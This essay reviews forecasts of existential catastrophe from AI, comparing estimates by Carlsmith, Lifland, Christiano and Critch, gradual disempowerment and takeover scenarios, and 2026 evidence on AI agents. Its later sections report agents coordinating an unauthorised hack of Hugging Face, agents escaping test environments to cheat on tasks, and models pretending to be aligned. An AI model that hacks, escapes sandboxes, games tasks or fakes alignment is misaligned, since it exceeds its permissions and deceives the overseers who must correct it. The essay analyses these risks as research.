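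Correction also depends on whether people want it. Carlsmith describes two ways attempts to correct power-seeking systems could fail. AI might improve too fast for anyone to learn from the early failures, or developers who take precautions might fall behind those who don't. Neither problem requires the AI to have plans. A bank with a flawed forecasting program might keep using it for fear of losing business to rivals who use the same program.

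We can't tell from Carlsmith's numbers how large he thinks the remaining risk is. He would add a percentage point or two to his 5%, but this is partly for APS systems that people deploy by accident, not only for weakly agentic systems. He leaves out catastrophes without misaligned power-seeking, such as those from AI that gives power to the wrong people, or AI whose objectives go wrong disastrously without leading it to seek power. He gives no probability for these, and at most offers the correctability argument.

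### Lifland's gap

In his review, Lifland estimates a 30% chance of Carlsmith's scenario and a 35% to 40% chance of any existential catastrophe through AI. The difference is 5 to 10 percentage points, or between a seventh and a quarter of his total.

The gap doesn't measure the risk from weakly agentic systems, because it includes misuse, and people can misuse an obedient planner as easily as a tool. It also includes some takeovers by APS systems. Lifland's example of a route that the premises miss is a system that someone deploys even though deploying it doesn't look attractive.

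But a catastrophe that doesn't depend on agentic systems can't satisfy all six premises, so its probability must be part of the gap of 5 to 10 points. If Lifland's two figures are consistent, his remainder is no larger than that gap and is probably smaller.

### Christiano's breakdown

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, published a more detailed set of guesses in 2023. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, defining a takeover as AI systems governing the world while neither sharing our values nor caring much about helping us. Of this, 15 percentage points were for systems that humans build and 7 were for systems that those systems later build.

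He also described two other ways humanity could ruin its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He gave a 9% chance that most humans would die without a takeover, for example in a more destructive war or through terrorism. He gave another 15% chance that humanity would do itself irreversible damage in some other way, such as by going collectively crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. These two risks made up slightly more than half of his 46% total, which included takeovers.

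Christiano warned readers not to take the numbers too seriously. He said they were precise to about half a significant figure, and that he might say 50% one day and 33% or 66% on another. The difference between 9% and 15% therefore means little. His view that the other routes were about as dangerous as takeover is more informative.

Those other routes don't need an AI that seeks power, but many of them may still need agents. AI that makes human labour obsolete would almost certainly include planners, and obedient planners could design weapons that make a war far more destructive. Christiano also wouldn't describe all of these deaths as "from AI", since he expected AI to speed up other dangerous technologies. The 24 percentage points he assigned to outcomes other than takeover are another upper bound on the remainder, probably a loose one.

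He also partly answered the correctability argument. He thought the world was reasonably robust against extinction, but not against takeover or other failures that lack outside feedback to correct them. When a medicine kills patients, the deaths give everyone else a reason to withdraw it. If a whole society adopts a disastrous ideology, the people who would have to correct the mistake also believe in the ideology.

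A commenter who gave similar odds of takeover was more sceptical about other risks, because he thought it would take active effort to cause a catastrophe. This is close to Carlsmith's view, although the commenter still gave some weight to deliberate misuse.

### Critch's two kinds of extinction

*My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024) gives the largest figure for extinction by a route other than loss of control. Critch estimates a 35% chance that humanity loses control of one of the first AGI systems and goes extinct as a result. He adds 50% for a slower process he calls industrial dehumanisation, which brings the chance of extinction by about 2050 to 85%.

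In the slower process, companies automate mining, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight until these industries can sustain themselves without people. Industries that serve only people, such as health care and agriculture, decline. Humanity eventually dies out through pollution, exhausted resources or war. Critch expects this because 1% to 10% of people would tolerate it, and would gain power along the way. Some would care more about their own goals than about human survival, while others would welcome machines as our successors. He says he has met a surprising number of AI developers who feel that way.

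This scenario doesn't require any AI to disobey. Critch stresses that teaching AI to obey wouldn't help if its owners were indifferent to human survival. His 50% therefore falls outside Carlsmith's argument, which is about unintended power-seeking. Most of it also falls outside the remainder, because AI that runs mines and factories without human help has to plan and probably has to understand what would happen if it lost its electricity supply. A reader who was certain that nobody would build agentic systems should reject most of the 50% along with the 35%.

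The correctability argument is weak when the people who benefit from a process want it to continue. But other people would resist them, and a reader of the post pointed out that most economic and political power belongs to people who would strongly oppose human extinction. The reader thought it would be harder to agree that extinction was coming and on what to do about it, but that AI could help with both over the years the process would take. This is a serious objection to a figure as high as 50%, which Critch supports with reasons but no calculation.

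| Estimate | Item | Probability | Does it depend on agentic systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | All six premises are true | 5% | Yes |
| | Other misaligned power-seeking | 1 to 2 points | Partly |
| Lifland | All six premises are true | 30% | Yes |
| | Any other AI-mediated catastrophe | 5 to 10 points | Partly |
| Christiano | AI takeover | 22% | Almost certainly |
| | Most humans die without a takeover | 9% | Not necessarily |
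| | Other irreversible damage | 15% | Not necessarily |
| Critch | Extinction through loss of control | 35% | Almost certainly |
| | Extinction through industrial dehumanisation | 50% | Mostly, but they can be obedient |

The rows cover different periods and outcomes. Carlsmith and Lifland estimate risk up to 2070, Christiano covers the ten years after powerful AI arrives, and Critch counts only extinction. None of the four gives a figure for weakly agentic systems alone.

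### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for a larger risk without a takeover. It argues that AI could permanently disempower humanity "without any coordinated power-seeking", through ordinary competition between companies and between states.

Their argument starts with why economies and governments serve people at all. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But the systems also depend on human work, and Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more. For example, you can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want your money, and you have money because someone wants your work. In the US, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy.

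If AI did people's work more cheaply, most people would stop earning wages, and companies would have less reason to make what people want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to care about its citizens. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to companies that didn't. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would speed up the change.

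In the milder of two results that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich through investments or government payments but lose their influence over the economy. In the more severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't meet their basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues count even the milder result as an enormous loss of human potential.

This argument challenges correctability at every step. People might not notice the problem, because the economy would be growing. The power AI systems already held wouldn't limit the harm, because people would keep giving them more. And correction would get harder, because strikes and boycotts work only while someone needs the strikers' labour or the boycotters' money. Carlsmith himself remarks that human abilities and values constrain today's corporations in ways that wouldn't apply to fully non-human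 ones.

The argument is weaker on timing. The tools of correction become ineffective only after AI has replaced a great deal of human work, and millions of people would notice losing their jobs long before that. Chin also classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and not the work of any single agent, and suggests managing much of the risk by making sure that people's needs are still met. A government could do that without understanding the inner workings of any AI system. Kulveit and colleagues reply that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, so people's political power would weaken along with their economic power. They call the risk substantial but don't give a probability.

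It is also unclear how much of this risk would remain without agentic systems. Programs that only recommend whom to hire or what to buy could displace many workers and shape many decisions. But Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies to hand investment and supply chains over to AI, and suggest some AI systems might effectively own themselves. Those systems would almost certainly be planners. The argument depends more on agency than on misaligned power-seeking.

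### Accumulating harms

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a route to existential catastrophe that depends less on advanced AI. She contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until some shock causes an irreversible collapse.

The harms, which people already study, include misinformation, loss of privacy, malicious use and economic instability. Kasirzadeh compares them to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which makes little difference by itself. Almost all of these harms are possible with weakly agentic systems, so her hypothesis is the clearest candidate for a risk that would remain if only such systems were built.

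Small harms spread over many years give people many chances to repair the damage, so the correctability argument might seem especially strong against this kind of risk. Whether the repairs succeed depends on how fast the harms arrive and how fast institutions repair them. If AI does 4 points of damage to a society's resilience each year, and institutions repair 10% of the accumulated damage each year, the damage levels off at 40 points, because 10% of 40 is 4. If the harms also weaken the institutions, so that they repair only 5% a year, the damage levels off at 80. A shock that the society could survive with 40 points of damage might destroy it at 80.

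So society might easily correct any one of these problems and still fail to correct all of them at once, particularly if misinformation and distrust make it harder to agree on what is wrong. The hypothesis therefore needs evidence about how quickly the damage accumulates and how quickly society can repair it. Kasirzadeh takes no position on whether to quantify the risk, and doesn't offer a probability.

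Anyone who did estimate this risk would have to decide how much of a collapse to attribute to AI, a question that already divided the expert panel in 2026. Forecasters who follow Ord's definition closely might also miss slow routes, because he thinks of an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event. An accumulative collapse ends with such an event, but gradual disempowerment may never have an identifiable date.

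### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects to both gradual routes. He argues that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that would slow it, and so describe society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks people would organise, argue and fight over AI, and that these conflicts could stop or reverse the process.

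Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who says that a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. Jedlička also points out that people respond to what they believe is happening. Fear of AI could therefore produce strong resistance before the harms were large, just as a rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers withdraw their money.

This is a version of the correctability argument in which political movements make the corrections. It is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do consider attempts to protect human influence through the state and culture, but expect them to fail because the same pressures would weaken every institution that might help. The disagreement is about whether people would act while the economy still depended on them.

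Resistance might not make the world safer overall. Jedlička coins the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in how society works, caused by people expecting extremely advanced AI. He thinks the most serious disruptions could come from this reaction as well as from the technology. A conflict over AI could prevent gradual disempowerment but become a terrible war. His criticism is therefore a reason to lower the probability of the specific scenarios described by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, but not necessarily the total probability of catastrophe.

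### When people do the planning

A person who wants power can supply the planning and strategic awareness that an AI lacks. An intelligence agency, for example, might have a program that is better than any human at hacking, persuasion and analysis but only carries out the tasks it receives. Officers would choose the targets, decide when to hide and work out how to respond if someone fights back. The program could help them gain control of other countries without having any model of what power is for.

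Software that does no planning of its own can already be used as a weapon on a small scale. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme, had no goals, and the attack required years of human planning and detailed intelligence. A far more capable program might let a small group do much more damage, and it might be built before AI that could manage such a campaign by itself.

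The correctability argument gives little reassurance here. The program wouldn't resist being switched off, but its owners would try to keep it running. They could hide it, copy it and use it against anyone who tried to stop them.

Human planners may still be easier to stop than an AI. They can direct only so many systems at once, and investigators might intercept their instructions. Police, courts and rival governments have long experience with ambitious people. A catastrophe would also have to be permanent, and a regime that relied on a few people's judgement could collapse when they died or quarrelled. But the regime could cause a catastrophe without killing everyone, by permanently taking away the rest of humanity's influence over the future.

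Carlsmith treats groups made up mainly of people, such as companies and nations, as human agents. His argument therefore leaves this route out, even though the officers and their program together plan and understand power. If the officers simply approved whatever the program proposed, the case would be closer to the modular systems he counts as APS, and the catastrophe would depend on the agency premise.

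The argument comes with no separate probability. The commenter on Christiano's figures gave misuse of AI a 10% chance of being existentially bad, but he was thinking of AI in general. Another writer put the chance that misaligned AI would kill or disempower everyone at 2.6%, and the chance that people would use AI to bring about such an outcome in other ways at about 8%. A reader can't tell from either person's estimates how well the AI would be able to plan.

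### Adding routes without counting a future twice

If a forecaster accepts Carlsmith's 5% and puts the chance of a catastrophe through gradual disempowerment at 4%, her total is 9% only if no future belongs to both groups. The general rule is

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, 50 contain Carlsmith's catastrophe and 40 contain the gradual one. Perhaps in 10 futures, people gradually hand over the economy and misaligned planners then use it to take control. Those 10 are in both groups, so 50 + 40 − 10 = 80 futures contain a catastrophe, and the total risk is 8%.

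| Relation between the routes | Futures in both groups | Total |
|---|---|---|
| They never occur together | 0 | 9% |
| They are statistically independent | 2 | 8.8% |
| A quarter of the gradual catastrophes also involve a takeover | 10 | 8% |
| All the gradual catastrophes also involve a takeover | 40 | 5% |

One catastrophe can also pre-empt another. If the forecaster means that gradual disempowerment has a 4% chance given that no takeover happens first, the 4% applies only to the 95% of futures without a takeover. It then adds 3.8 points, for a total of 8.8%. If she means that gradual disempowerment has a 4% chance of happening first, she can add the full 4 points, for a total of 9%.

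The commenter on Christiano's estimates seems to have allowed for this. He set aside 33% for futures that fit none of his categories. In the other 67%, he gave misuse a 10% chance and said that AI would take over before anyone solved alignment 40% of the time. Adding 10% to 40% would have given a total risk of 33.5%. He reported 31%, which is what we get if takeover can happen only where misuse hasn't already ruined things:

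0.67 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40) = 31%.

When a reader asked whether his two kinds of extinction overlapped, Critch explained how he separates them. If humanity loses control of an AI that then replaces human industry and kills everyone, he counts the extinction only under loss of control. The 50% covers only futures without such a loss of control, so he can add it to the 35% without double counting.

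Preventing loss of control may reduce Critch's total by less than 35 points, because the rescued futures could still end in extinction through industrial dehumanisation. Out of 100 futures, 65 escape loss of control, and industrial dehumanisation causes extinction in 50 of those, or 77%. If the rescued futures faced the same danger, perfect control over early AGI would reduce the risk of extinction only from 85% to 77%. Preventing industrial dehumanisation would reduce it from 85% to 35%. Industrial dehumanisation looks much more important partly because nothing comes after it in Critch's account.

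If the agency premise were false because people decided never to build agentic systems, the futures that avoided a takeover as a result would still be exposed to every other route to catastrophe. People would also rely more on weakly agentic systems for the work that agents would have done, which could make catastrophe by those routes more likely.

The routes can also influence each other in less obvious ways. The anonymous computer scientist who reviewed Carlsmith's report complained that it neglected correlations between misuse and misalignment. A serious but survivable case of misuse might frighten governments into regulating AI and so prevent a later takeover, or it might leave them too weak to prevent one. A forecaster who estimates each route separately can easily miss both effects.

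### New risks and new labels

Carlsmith's 5% estimate may already include some slow, peaceful catastrophes. He notes that a misaligned system could gain most of its power peacefully, such as by selling valuable goods and services. To an observer, that could look just like gradual disempowerment. The estimate includes such a catastrophe if the system sought power because its objectives were wrong and the other premises were true.

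A route belongs in the remainder if the catastrophe would still have happened had none of the AI systems been strategically aware planners. In the example above, 10 of the 40 gradual catastrophes were already among Carlsmith's 50. Suppose another 18 needed obedient planners to run the economy, and the last 12 could have happened with weakly agentic systems.

| Kind of catastrophe | Futures out of 1,000 | In Carlsmith's 5%? | In the remainder? |
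|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover without a gradual handover | 40 | Yes | No |
| Gradual handover, then takeover | 10 | Yes | No |
| Gradual handover to obedient planners | 18 | No | No |
| Gradual handover to weakly agentic systems | 12 | No | Yes |

Including gradual disempowerment raises the total from 5% to 8%, because it adds 30 futures that Carlsmith left out. But the remainder is only 1.2%. If the forecaster assumed that all gradual risk was independent of agency, she would put the remainder at 4%, more than three times the correct figure.

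A narrower definition of an APS system, such as one that excludes assemblies of tools, can also enlarge the remainder without adding any risk. Moving 5 of Carlsmith's 50 catastrophes into the remainder would raise it from 1.2% to 1.7% and leave the total at 8%.

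## What AI systems deployed by 2026 show about the premise

When Carlsmith published his report in 2021, most AI systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. By 2026 companies were using AI agents in ordinary business and investigating their failures. This makes the agency premise much more plausible, though the evidence is stronger for planning than for strategic awareness.

### The evidence in 2023

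Rose Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* gives a baseline from before most of these developments. She found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals. One program, for example, learned to score points in a boat-racing game by circling, crashing and catching fire instead of finishing the race. But she found no public example of an AI system seeking power because its goals were wrong.

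The lack of clear evidence of power-seeking may mean either that AI systems don't tend to seek power or that none of them was yet the kind of system that could. Hadshar interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk, and one suspected that the systems of the time weren't goal-directed enough to show real power-seeking. Another said that nobody had seen a mistake like the one in the story of an AI that takes over the world to fetch a coffee, but that no AI could yet reason at the level where it would occur. Hadshar didn't interview any sceptics, who might have favoured the explanation that AI systems don't tend to seek power.

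If the researchers were right, the lack of examples in 2023 was only weak evidence that AI was safe. As more capable agents come into use, their behaviour becomes better evidence of whether AI is safe.

### Incentives and deployment

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reports a May and June survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, 12% of respondents said their organisations were scaling up AI agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management, 10% in software engineering and 3% in manufacturing.

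The incentives could be strong even though these percentages are low, because a company may badly want agents that it can't yet get to work. Carlsmith's premise 2 also covers the whole period to 2070. People in business have tended to expect changes too soon. The share of respondents who predicted AI-related job cuts in the previous year's survey was about twice the share who reported any in the latest one.

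More importantly, most of these agents may not be the kind Carlsmith had in mind. McKinsey describes agentic systems as able to act autonomously across workflows, which suggests that they plan. But an agent that resets passwords or files documents doesn't need to model what would follow from gaining power over people. The survey is therefore good evidence that businesses want AI that plans, but weaker evidence that they want APS systems.

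Suppose a reader starts with Carlsmith's 80% for premise 2. She thinks there was a 90% chance of seeing this much use of agents by 2026 if the incentives to build APS systems are going to be strong. If they aren't, she puts the chance at 45%, because businesses might want simple agents anyway. Her new probability should be

0.8 × 0.9 ÷ (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.45) = 89%.

That would raise Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 5.7%. To become nearly certain, she would need evidence that would be much less likely if only simple agents were in demand.

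### Planning and strategic awareness

Some of the best evidence about what agents can do comes from cases where they misbehaved. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators spent six days at OpenAI studying how its agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that Anthropic reported agents escaping from closed test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

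Agents probably couldn't keep up a joint operation for days without planning. The incident also resembles Carlsmith's example of the electrical-grid AI that seeks power by breaking into other computers. Someone repeating Hadshar's review in 2026 would struggle to conclude that there were no public examples, though she might reasonably call this one a small and temporary gain of power.

The evidence that deployed systems have strategic awareness is less complete. Agents that break into a computer to help with a task are acting as if they understood that access is useful, but strategic awareness requires a much broader understanding of power. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the most serious ones, with the agents' "motives" as a central question. Without that work, it is difficult to tell whether an agent was following a strategy or just kept trying things until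 it happened to find a way in.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which AI systems deceived people when deception was a logical step towards a goal. In some, language models pretended to be aligned. A model that does this seems to know something about its own training. This knowledge is situational awareness, which is only partial evidence of strategic awareness.

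Bengio and colleagues also treat agency as a matter of degree. It depends on a system's intelligence, how strongly it pursues goals, and its affordances, meaning the actions open to it. A person with locked-in syndrome can be highly intelligent but has almost no affordances. By this measure, a developer can make a model more agentic just by connecting it to the internet. If agency comes in degrees, there may be no clear date on which the agency premise becomes true, and two people looking at the same agents in 2026 could disagree about whether it already has.

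### Whether current systems are capable enough

A system can plan and understand power without meeting Carlsmith's standard for advanced capability, which is to outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power. Bengio and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that AI had mastered 200 languages, beaten every human at Go and beaten the vast majority of people in mathematics and programming competitions. Winning at Go brings little power, and the competition results don't show that AI outperformed the best humans in mathematics or programming.

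AI has improved a lot since then, so the answer now depends heavily on what counts as a task. An AI could be more persuasive than any human in a single conversation but unable to run an election campaign. It could solve problems that the best mathematicians can't and still need people to choose a research programme. If a single conversation or problem counts as a task, some systems may already meet the standard.

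A stricter reading of the premise requires AI that can do the whole job without people. In McKinsey's survey, eight in ten respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, which suggests they were still doing much of the work. But the survey covers ordinary businesses, which may be slow to use what the best systems can do.

Whether current systems meet the capability bar doesn't affect whether the incentives exist. Drug companies have had strong incentives to cure Alzheimer's disease for decades, but nobody has managed it. In the same way, premise 2 could already be true of a system that nobody can yet build. The capability bar is part of premise 1, which requires only that APS systems become feasible by 2070. A reader who thinks current systems fall short can still be almost sure that a future system will meet the bar by then.

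### What happens if the first two premises are certain

The evidence doesn't justify complete certainty about either premise, but assuming certainty shows the most that the estimates could change for this reason alone. The table keeps the last four probabilities the same.

| Estimate | Original product | Premise 2 certain | Premises 1 and 2 certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | 5.1% | 6.4% | 9.9% |
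| Invited reviewers (medians) | 8.9% | 11.1% | 15.9% |
| Superforecasters, May 2023 (medians) | 0.21% | 0.23% | 0.29% |
| One superforecaster, 2022 | 0.12% | 0.24% | 4.8% |

Carlsmith's product almost doubles, while the superforecasters' rises by less than half, because they were already more confident that APS systems would be feasible and in demand. The ratio of his product to theirs would therefore rise from about 25 to 34.

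The superforecaster in the last row is an exception. This person gave feasibility only a 5% chance and strong incentives 50%, but thought APS systems would be fairly dangerous if built. The arrival of such systems should raise this forecaster's estimate of catastrophe about 40-fold. Most of the others had low totals for different reasons. Of the 20 superforecasters who gave a number for every premise in 2022, only two would exceed Carlsmith's 9.9% if we set their first two premises to 100%.

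Carlsmith (2023), in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, uses an example he credits to Katja Grace to explain why someone's estimate can rise like this even if nothing surprising has happened. You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall would be big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will tell you so. When you reach that point and see no sign, your risk rises to 10%, as you expected, and you still expect to survive.

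Carlsmith adds that a consistent forecaster should never think there is more than a 50% chance that their estimate will later double, or more than a 10% chance that it will grow tenfold. His 2021 numbers are exactly at this limit. He gave the first two premises a 52% chance of both being true, and learning that both are true would multiply his total estimate by 1.92 (1 ÷ 0.52). His numbers reach the limit because his argument counts no risk in futures where either premise is false.

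The arrival of agents can't by itself explain why a reader who accepted Carlsmith's numbers in 2021 now puts the risk of catastrophe at 30%. She must also have learned something about how dangerous agents are, or decided that she misjudged the danger before.

### Whether forecasters have revised the premise

Carlsmith made a change of the second kind. He had raised his total to more than 10% by May 2022, and *Predictable updating about AI risk* explains why. His earlier 5%, combined with his 65% for feasibility, implied that when he saw the first APS systems, he would be about 92% sure that humanity would be all right. He realised that he would be far more frightened than that. He wasn't sure whether he had received enough new evidence to justify the change or had been wrong in 2021.

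He explains how dangerous the systems would be once they were feasible, but doesn't mention premise 2. Incentives also can't account for the whole increase, because even if he had become certain of both of the first two premises, his total would have been 9.9%. To get above 10%, he must have raised at least one of the later probabilities or added routes that the premises leave out.

*AI Probability Trees*, another writer's summary of the report, notes that Carlsmith no longer fully endorses his original probabilities. He doesn't seem to have published a new set. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gives only a "double-digit" probability that the technology will destroy humanity's future. He also writes that working out the most promising plan for making superintelligence safe made him more pessimistic, which is another reason to raise the probabilities of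 the later premises.

The superforecasters last updated premise 2 in May 2023, so their 90% doesn't take account of the agents that companies have deployed since.

### Why the later premises may change too

The table assumes we can learn that agents are coming without learning anything about what they are like. In practice, the same evidence often bears on both questions.

The incidents METR documented give some support to premise 3, on the difficulty of alignment. Developers had trained these agents and wanted to use them, but the agents still did things nobody intended. Hadshar describes earlier experiments in which more capable programs strayed further, sometimes suddenly, from what their designers wanted when the goals were badly specified. If this holds for agents too, the problem could get worse as they become more capable.

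The possibility that APS systems will arrive early is another reason for concern. Carlsmith's probabilities for the later premises cover systems that arrive at any time before 2070. A system that arrives in 2028 has 42 years within his period to cause a trillion dollars of damage and disempower humanity, while one that arrives in 2068 has two. Early arrival also gives people less time to prepare. Both points suggest higher probabilities for premises 4 and 5 than he gave in 2021.

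But the incidents were also warnings, and they came while the damage was far below a trillion dollars. Companies can study them, restrict what agents can reach and change how they train them. This should lower the probability of premise 5 for anyone who had expected dangerous AI to appear without warning, provided that people act on the warnings. METR found incidents at all the major companies, which could mean that the companies haven't yet acted or that they have become better at noticing incidents. To judge whether dozens of incidents is a lot, we would need to know how many times agents ran without trouble.

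The forum post *My p(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* revisits an estimate after a year. The writer had hoped that more intelligent AI would also be morally better, but became less hopeful after seeing agents break into databases and do other things that the agents admitted were wrong. However, the writer became more optimistic that people would identify a misaligned AI and stop it from taking over.

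Suppose a reader is certain of Carlsmith's first two premises, that agents are feasible and in demand. If she raises premise 3 from 40% to 60%, his total becomes 14.8%. If she instead leaves premise 3 alone and halves premise 5 to 20% because the early warnings reassure her, the total is 4.9%, slightly less than his original 5.1%.

### Scientist AI

People could decide not to build agentic AI even if it is feasible and in demand. Bengio and colleagues argue for an alternative, Scientist AI, which would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. Developers would train it to get these probabilities right, whereas they train today's chatbots partly to imitate people and give answers people like.

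A system that only predicts can still influence events. If it forecasts that a candidate will lose an election, for example, voters may give up on the candidate and make the forecast come true. A system rewarded for accuracy might learn to exploit this. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose keeping its training separate from the real-world effects of its answers. They also propose asking it about an imaginary world in which it doesn't exist or has no influence, so that it would have nothing to gain from choosing one answer over another.

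Proponents of Scientist AI expect it to be useful for science, including medicine, and for research on building safer AI. It could propose hypotheses and help design experiments without being an agent. Carlsmith's reply about tool AI applies here too, since choosing an experiment for what it will probably reveal looks like planning by his definition. Even so, Scientist AI might lack strategic awareness.

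Someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent. Bengio and colleagues explain that a user could ask it how to achieve a goal, carry out its advice, report what happened and ask again. If a program did the asking and acting, the result could count as an APS system, like Carlsmith's automated chief executive. A very capable Scientist AI could therefore make premise 1 more likely. Bengio and colleagues want technical guardrails, security and laws to prevent people from using Scientist AI this way.

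### Pressure to build agents anyway

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge the incentives to build agents. They cite an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about $10 quadrillion, and argue that competition between companies and between countries favours systems that act more autonomously. They compare this to the Cuban Missile Crisis, when two governments, each seeking an advantage over the other, risked a nuclear war that both would have lost. They think only global coordination can solve the problem, and hope countries would find it easier to agree on limits if they could get most of the benefits of AI without agents.

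The argument that building agents is a choice is weakest on customer demand. Scientist AI could replace agents where customers want answers, but many want the work done for them. Branwen made this point about driving and share trading years earlier, and the businesses now expanding their use of agents in IT seem to agree with him.

An AI company that stops development on its own may achieve little. In a comment on Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader quotes Holden Karnofsky, who discussed tool AI in 2012. Karnofsky said that if he ran an AI company and wasn't sure whether its system was dangerous, his decision to pause would depend largely on whether pausing might persuade governments and other companies to act, or whether they would laugh and carry on. Carlsmith supports a global ban on developing superintelligence until people understand far better how to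 do it safely, but he took a job at Anthropic, partly because he thinks the AI industry would be worse without Anthropic.

Scientist AI might do more good as a guardrail for agents than as a replacement for them. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and block it if the probability was too high. People would still build agents, so the agency premise would be true, but the later premises would become less likely.

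The two uses would affect Carlsmith's total differently. With premises 1 and 2 certain, the total is 9.9%. If the proposal creates an extra 10% chance that the whole world avoids agentic AI despite the incentives, the total falls to 8.9%. If people build agents anyway, but guardrails reduce premise 4 from 65% to 40%, it falls to 6.1% instead. Guardrails would work that well only if the companies and governments most tempted to take risks also used them and accepted the resulting delays and refusals.
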